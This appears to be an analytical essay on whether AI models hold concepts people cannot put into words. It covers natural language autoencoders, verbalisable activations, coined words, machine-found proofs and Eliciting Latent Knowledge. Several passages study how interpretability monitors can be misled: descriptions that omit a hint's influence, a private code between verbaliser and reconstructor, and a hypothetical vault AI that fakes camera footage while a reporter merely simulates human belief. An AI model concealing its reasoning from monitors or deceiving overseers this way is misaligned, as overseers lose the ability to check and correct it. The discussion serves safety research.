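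Readers have some ways of telling which claims in the descriptions to trust. True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although this pattern is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming what they suggest by other means.

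Putting a network's internal states into words can work well. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

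The researchers could check the claims about Korean records against the text. They have no comparable text for checking claims about a model's reasoning, and the error rate for those claims may differ.

### Picking out a state without explaining it

Even a description with no invented details might not tell us what a state does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description identifies the right activation. They imagine a description which says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words. If so, we could delete the part about softening bad news without lowering the reconstruction score. We could also replace it with a false explanation, as long as the new wording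 did not change the reconstruction.

Their other example builds on an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas that was active before the model answered "Austin", and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, so a reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. But only the first gives any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

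Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and they acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never rely on it alone. They also accept that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the model's behaviour. In their view, this intervention, rather than the quality of the reconstruction, shows that the word refers to a state with some influence on the rhyme. They suggest making the procedure a routine test, in which researchers edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they should mark the claim as unverified. Otherwise, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

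An activation is also a snapshot, so a description of it may miss the steps that produced it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a similar tool that would describe in words how activations change from one layer to a later one.

Whether a description explains what an internal state does matters less for ineffability than whether it conveys what the state is about. From "the Lone Star State", we can learn that a state is about Texas without learning anything about the model's reasoning. More seriously, a description could identify a state whose content nobody understands, much as we could borrow the angels' word by piggybacking. Šekrst and Geld mention Saul Kripke's example of the stick in Paris whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to, without giving the phrase's meaning. If a network had a xeno-representation, the verbaliser might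 describe the texts in which it occurs well enough for the reconstructor to find it. The description would then be fluent and score well, and we would have no sign that anything was missing.

### A code that looks like English

The words might not even have their usual meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compares the verbaliser and reconstructor to players in a signalling game, who can succeed with any code they share. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "mouse", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions and their score would stay the same, but a human reader would misunderstand both words. Denamganaï proves that any consistent relabelling leaves the score unchanged. Even a perfect score therefore cannot show that the words mean what readers take them to mean.

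Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor cannot depend much on exact wording. A code that swapped the meanings of words might survive translation, because the reconstructor could treat the French word for "mouse" as it treated the English one. But the rhyme experiment counts against such a swap, since writing "mouse" in the description led the model to write "mouse" in the poem. Both parts also began their training on ordinary summaries, which makes a swap unlikely.

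Denamganaï's own experiments used two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. His main result concerns how well a reader of the descriptions can tell a true account of a conversation from fluent false ones that change one or two claims. On his scale, 0% is what a reader achieves with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with between 92% and 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. He found signs of a private code between the verbaliser and reconstructor for Gemma but not for Qwen, and the code did not explain his main result.

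He also reports a test by other researchers in which a natural language autoencoder began training with implausible descriptions. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. A few accurate clues may therefore be enough for a good reconstruction.

In Denamganaï's most useful experiment for our question, some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. He compared runs with and without the hint to find out whether it had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint. The omitted fact, that the hint caused the answer, is easy to put into words, so an omission from a description is weak evidence that the missing content is beyond words. Denamganaï did not test the systems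 built for Claude, and larger models may leave out less.

### What a model is in a position to report

We might instead ask which of its own states a model can talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that put a model in a position to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They estimated how a small change to the activation at one layer would affect the final layer, at that point in the text and at all later points, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

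J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying an activation by J shows roughly how it would affect the final layer in a typical context. The model's usual procedure for choosing words then turns the result into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Each word has its own direction, and the J-space consists of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts.

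In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the list just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The J-space also affects reasoning. A Claude model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changed the answer to 6.

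A component's share of an activation's variance is a poor guide to its effect on what the model says. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of individual concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it, then used each part alone to try to change which item the model reported thinking of. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the part inside, but in only 5% when they used the much larger part outside.

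The other 90% of an activation, which lies outside the J-space, is not necessarily beyond words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Some state outside the J-space must have carried the information that the passage was in Spanish. Claude could use this information but did not report it, and we can easily state it.

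The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for report and reasoning by entering a channel that many parts of the brain share. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. If the comparison is good, the gap between using information and reporting it is less surprising. A person can speak grammatically for years without being able to state the rules, though a linguist may state them easily.

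The method also has the opposite limitation. It matches activations with words the model already has, and in its basic form only with single-token words. A concept with no word could influence the model's reasoning without ever appearing on the list. But some of the concepts the method misses do have words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results, among other changes. The new version is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

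### Coining words for machine concepts

If our vocabulary is the problem, we could extend it. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for human concepts we want to teach machines and for machine concepts we want to learn. They add a word to a model's vocabulary, use it in many requests, and train only the list of numbers that represents the word until the model gives the kind of response they want.

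Two of the three experiments teach a human concept to Gemma, one of Google's language models. In one, a new word replaces "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these requirements when the request used ordinary English, but often did with the new word. In the other, the new word stands for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance in ten. Gemma's guesses were much more varied with the new word.

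In their third experiment, the researchers tried to convey a concept from machine to human. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word, written here as "good-M", on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A request for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe produced an effusive one, and a request for an "extremely not good-M" recipe produced a refusal, although the training had never included "not". On average, Gemma scored answers to the first kind of request 3.8 out of 5 and answers to the second kind 3.2. The word combines with "extremely" and "not" much as an ordinary adjective does. But we already had a description of the concept, "what Gemma scores highly", so the experiment does not show that people can learn a machine concept they could not otherwise express.

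In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, the researchers asked Gemma what its new words meant. They tested each answer by putting it in place of the new word and seeing whether the model behaved in the same way. They trained words for seven simple concepts and measured how much of the gap each wording closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples it had learned from:

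| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, Gemma's descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words. The worst result in the table was for using the word "like" a lot, where Gemma's own description closed only a third of the gap. Anyone can put that concept into words, so a model's failure to describe a concept may be due more to its limited ability to describe than to the concept itself.

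A description can also work without making sense to us, as happened when researchers replaced the new word for single-sentence answers with "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. This test therefore has the same weakness as a reconstruction score, because a wording that misleads people can still have the right effect on a machine.

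Some people think we do not need new words, since we can always explain an unfamiliar concept by combining ones we know. Hewitt and colleagues allow that this may be possible but reply that it might be far too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time we mentioned it, and could not easily form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for coining words, but it concerns time and memory. Neither side claims that machines have concepts that are ineffable in Hofweber's sense.

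Hewitt and colleagues recognise that a new word does not by itself give someone understanding. They say that a useful word must refer to something the learner could grasp with some help, as the chess grandmasters could with AlphaZero's concepts. Machine translation systems can also have trouble with words that people coin. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites earlier research in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved translation quality.

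### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account has proved hard to obtain, but turning internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

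Models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Researchers therefore learn less from what a model writes and depend more on translations of its internal states, which they often have no independent way to check.

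## Whether what cannot be stated can still be checked

An interpreter who cannot trust a translation of a thought may still be able to check a claim that depends on that thought. Suppose a machine factors 8,051 by a method nobody can follow and reports that it is 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without understanding the thought behind the claim or even being able to state it. But they do have to understand the claim to know what to check.

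### Proofs that nobody has followed

Mathematicians can check whole proofs in much the same way. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in an exact formal language. It accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps, so it can certify a proof that no human has read.

Somebody has to understand the theorem, even if nobody understands the proof. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that a certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from the formal assumptions. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intend. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 7 = 0 is a theorem. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the theorem to be about ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

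I think a certificate by itself is worth more than some writers allow. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) objects that a proof only a machine can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. But from that bit we know that a particular theorem is true, and people use theorems all the time without having read the proofs.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it. He accepts that such a theorem would be true, but says mathematicians also want to learn from a proof, build on it and eventually teach it. Everyone in this dispute can accept that a proof can be verified without being understood, and disagree only about how much of mathematics such verification leaves out.

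### What people did with proofs that machines found

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that experts had worked on for decades. We can therefore look at how well people restated the proofs.

One of these problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could do much better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters mainly for theory.

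An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found the new algorithm, in a 16-million-token session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences. A model certified the main results in Lean only after they had written the paper, so in this case people understood the results before a model formally certified them.

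The algorithm also builds on known methods. It modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm, which uses an identity due to Arnold Schönhage. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried something similar with other identities, without success.

Later in October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler proof of a weaker result, again with help from AI. It starts from this version of the identity:

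Σⱼ₌₁³ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

Here p₃ = 0, q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and the xs and ys can be any numbers. School algebra is enough to check it. Each square bracket equals (x₁ + x₂)yⱼ + x₁qⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. When we add the three brackets, the first terms cancel against the product after the minus sign, and the second terms sum to zero because the qs do.

Someone could check every line of this and still not see why the identity is useful, since it uses seven multiplications to find a sum that needs only two. It is useful because the algorithm has to find many such sums, and with the right xs and ys, each sum can share six of its seven products with others. Karingula and Lovett show that the number of shared products can be as small as we like compared with the number of sums. If there is one shared product for every ten sums, each sum takes an average of 1.1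 multiplications instead of 2. The method also needs many extra additions, but these don't outweigh the savings when the matrices are long and thin.

Other proofs took more work to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that Dana Moshkovitz spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. She studied it with GPT-6 Astra and with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and then gave two whiteboard talks on it.

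For the simpler proof of the 3SUM result, a large group of AI agents explored strategies and simplifications. Karingula and Lovett directed the work, judged the agents' arguments, and refined the proof with help from ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI also announced an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to *The Wandering Must Continue*, OpenAI has released a formal version in Lean, so a computer can check the proof even if people cannot follow it.

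The proofs that people have restated are good evidence that a machine can make a major discovery without using concepts we cannot understand, but weaker evidence that we could translate whatever a machine thinks. The mathematicians worked from written arguments, not from the internal states that produced them, and the models had learned to write mathematics from human examples. We also hear more about proofs that somebody managed to explain. Tao notes that a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős contains dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has yet vouched for.

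Machine proofs differ from human ones. Mathematicians often shorten a proof by proving a lemma once and reusing it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31% of the logical compression available to them, compared with 73% in mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. The gap is smaller for proofs that call no automation (55% against 86%). *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs.

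Neither finding suggests that the machines were using foreign concepts. A proof can be repetitive and oddly organised even when it is written in a language that people invented. Each step of a Lean proof is also simple enough for a person to check, so the proof may be too long for us but cannot be structurally ineffable.

Mathematics is a favourable case for other reasons too. People can usually state the problem exactly before anyone solves it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and it requires no observation of the world. Outside mathematics, we often lack some or all of these advantages.

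### Discoveries that no proof assistant can check

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) worries that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge that people cannot understand, perhaps in concepts that do not map onto ours. He compares this to chess, where players trust engines whose moves they often cannot explain. He also draws on Kuhn and suggests that conceptual revolutions that once took generations could take AI systems months or years.

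Chess players can trust an engine because it wins, and everyone agrees on what winning is. We can sometimes test a scientific discovery in a similar way. Carter gives the example of metformin, which people have taken for diabetes for over 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Researchers could still test whether it lowered patients' blood sugar. They could run the same kind of trial on a drug that an AI system proposed for reasons nobody could state. Carter therefore goes too far when he says that discoveries we cannot interpret "cannot be deployed", though he accepts that legibility is a matter of degree.

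A trial is less informative than a proof, however. It covers only the patients, doses and effects that the researchers studied, whereas an explanation might help them predict what would happen in other cases. People also had a reason to try metformin, because it came from a long history of herbal medicine, chemistry and animal studies. If AI systems proposed a million drugs without giving reasons that people could understand, nobody could run trials on them all.

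Carter thinks the main risk is that useful discoveries will be lost among more output than any human institution can process. Tao similarly expects AI systems to produce proofs faster than people can verify or understand them. In Hofweber's terms, such discoveries would be out of reach only because we lack time, so they would not be ineffable.

Carter recommends building a "translation layer" of systems that explain AI discoveries to people. But we would need a way to tell whether an explanation was faithful to the discovery or merely convincing.

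### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raises this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each of many possible sequences of actions. It then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might look good because it would protect the diamond, or because it would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the system correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the system probably represents the tampering somewhere internally. We would like to ask the system directly whether the diamond is still there.

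Christiano and colleagues suggest training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the first network's internal states. People can supply the right answers only in cases simple enough that they can be sure what happened. The researchers hope the reporter will learn to be a direct translator, which finds the answer in the first network's own representation of the world. For example, the first network might record what is at each position in space without having any concept of being inside the vault. A direct translator could look up the diamond's position and work out whether it lies within the walls.

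But the reporter might become a human simulator instead, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. These are the answers the two reporters would give to "Is the diamond in the vault?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
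| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases correctly, but both reporters get those right, so training on these labels would not favour the translator. In the third case, the video would fool people, so any label they gave would reward the simulator.

One remedy is for a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the correct labels. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an ideal observer who thinks of every trick a human could. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows.

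Christiano and colleagues argue that even if AI assistants taught people more physics, training a network may remain a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any science people can understand. If we went further and adopted whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, it might have no part that obviously corresponded to a diamond, so we would not know how to use it to answer our question.

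Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correspondence between such a model and our own. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. A system might think in terms of atoms where we think in terms of solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy differences that can't be described so neatly.

The fact we want to know can be stated in English as "the diamond is gone." But the reporter can produce this sentence, or its opposite, without translating anything. Similarly, descriptions from natural language autoencoders can score well and still mislead a human reader.

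### Where the problem stands in 2026

Nobody has a general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training that depends only on feedback about a system's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. In the paper's framework, the questioner and the system share a name for every variable, so the problem arises even between minds with the same concepts, and a difference in concepts can only make it harder.

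The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so training of this kind might still work in practice. It also does not rule out methods that examine how a system reaches its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that it can then answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. But nobody can supply an ideal evaluator during training, so the model would have to extrapolate from worse ones.

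*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that distinguishes claims about the world from claims about what people say. For example, we could ask it how likely it is that a diamond is in a vault, rather than how likely a person is to say so. Because the predictor uses the same language for things it has observed and things it has not, it should be able to answer questions that never came up in training. The proposal covers only beliefs that a system can put into words, such as a belief about whether the diamond is in the vault.

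### Dangers that nobody can name

If we can put a question in human terms, we can usually state its answer too. This is clearest for yes-or-no questions. If the sub-algebra hypothesis is right, it is also true of most other ordinary questions, even if there are many ineffable facts. The visitor with sonar may be unable to tell us what a moth's echo feels like, but it can tell us whether there is a moth in a box, and we can open the box to check. So foreign concepts need not prevent ordinary checks. The vault is a harder case because we have to choose a plan before we can look inside, and afterwards we may have only the camera to go by.

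Pierucci and colleagues point out a different limitation. People who monitor AI systems look for things they can specify, such as deception, manipulation and power seeking. If a plan were dangerous because of a distinction no human could state, nobody would think to ask about that distinction. Even a perfectly honest translator would not help, because it would answer only the questions we asked.

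We could ask about the harm instead of its cause. Miners at Schneeberg in Saxony died of lung disease for centuries before anyone discovered radioactivity. They had no concept of the radon they were breathing, but they could see that miners were dying young. Most harms we care about will likewise involve something we can describe, such as deaths or a missing diamond. In principle, we could ask an AI system whether a plan would kill anyone, even if we could never understand how.

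This is a good reply to the claim that we cannot ask about such dangers at all, but it gives us less protection than we would like. The miners learned of the danger from the deaths. To learn of one in advance, we would have to rely on the system's answer, and we might not be able to tell whether a translator or a simulator produced it. A mining company today can test the air for radon, but we could not test the system for the dangerous distinction ourselves.

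We may be able to detect such a danger without naming it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* follows up the work on the vault by trying to separate predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. We would first study how the network arrives at its prediction in cases where we are confident that the diamond is safe. If the network later makes the same prediction for a different reason, we can reject the plan without knowing that reason. This test might also reject many plans that are safe but unusual, and it would miss any danger already present in the cases we trusted.
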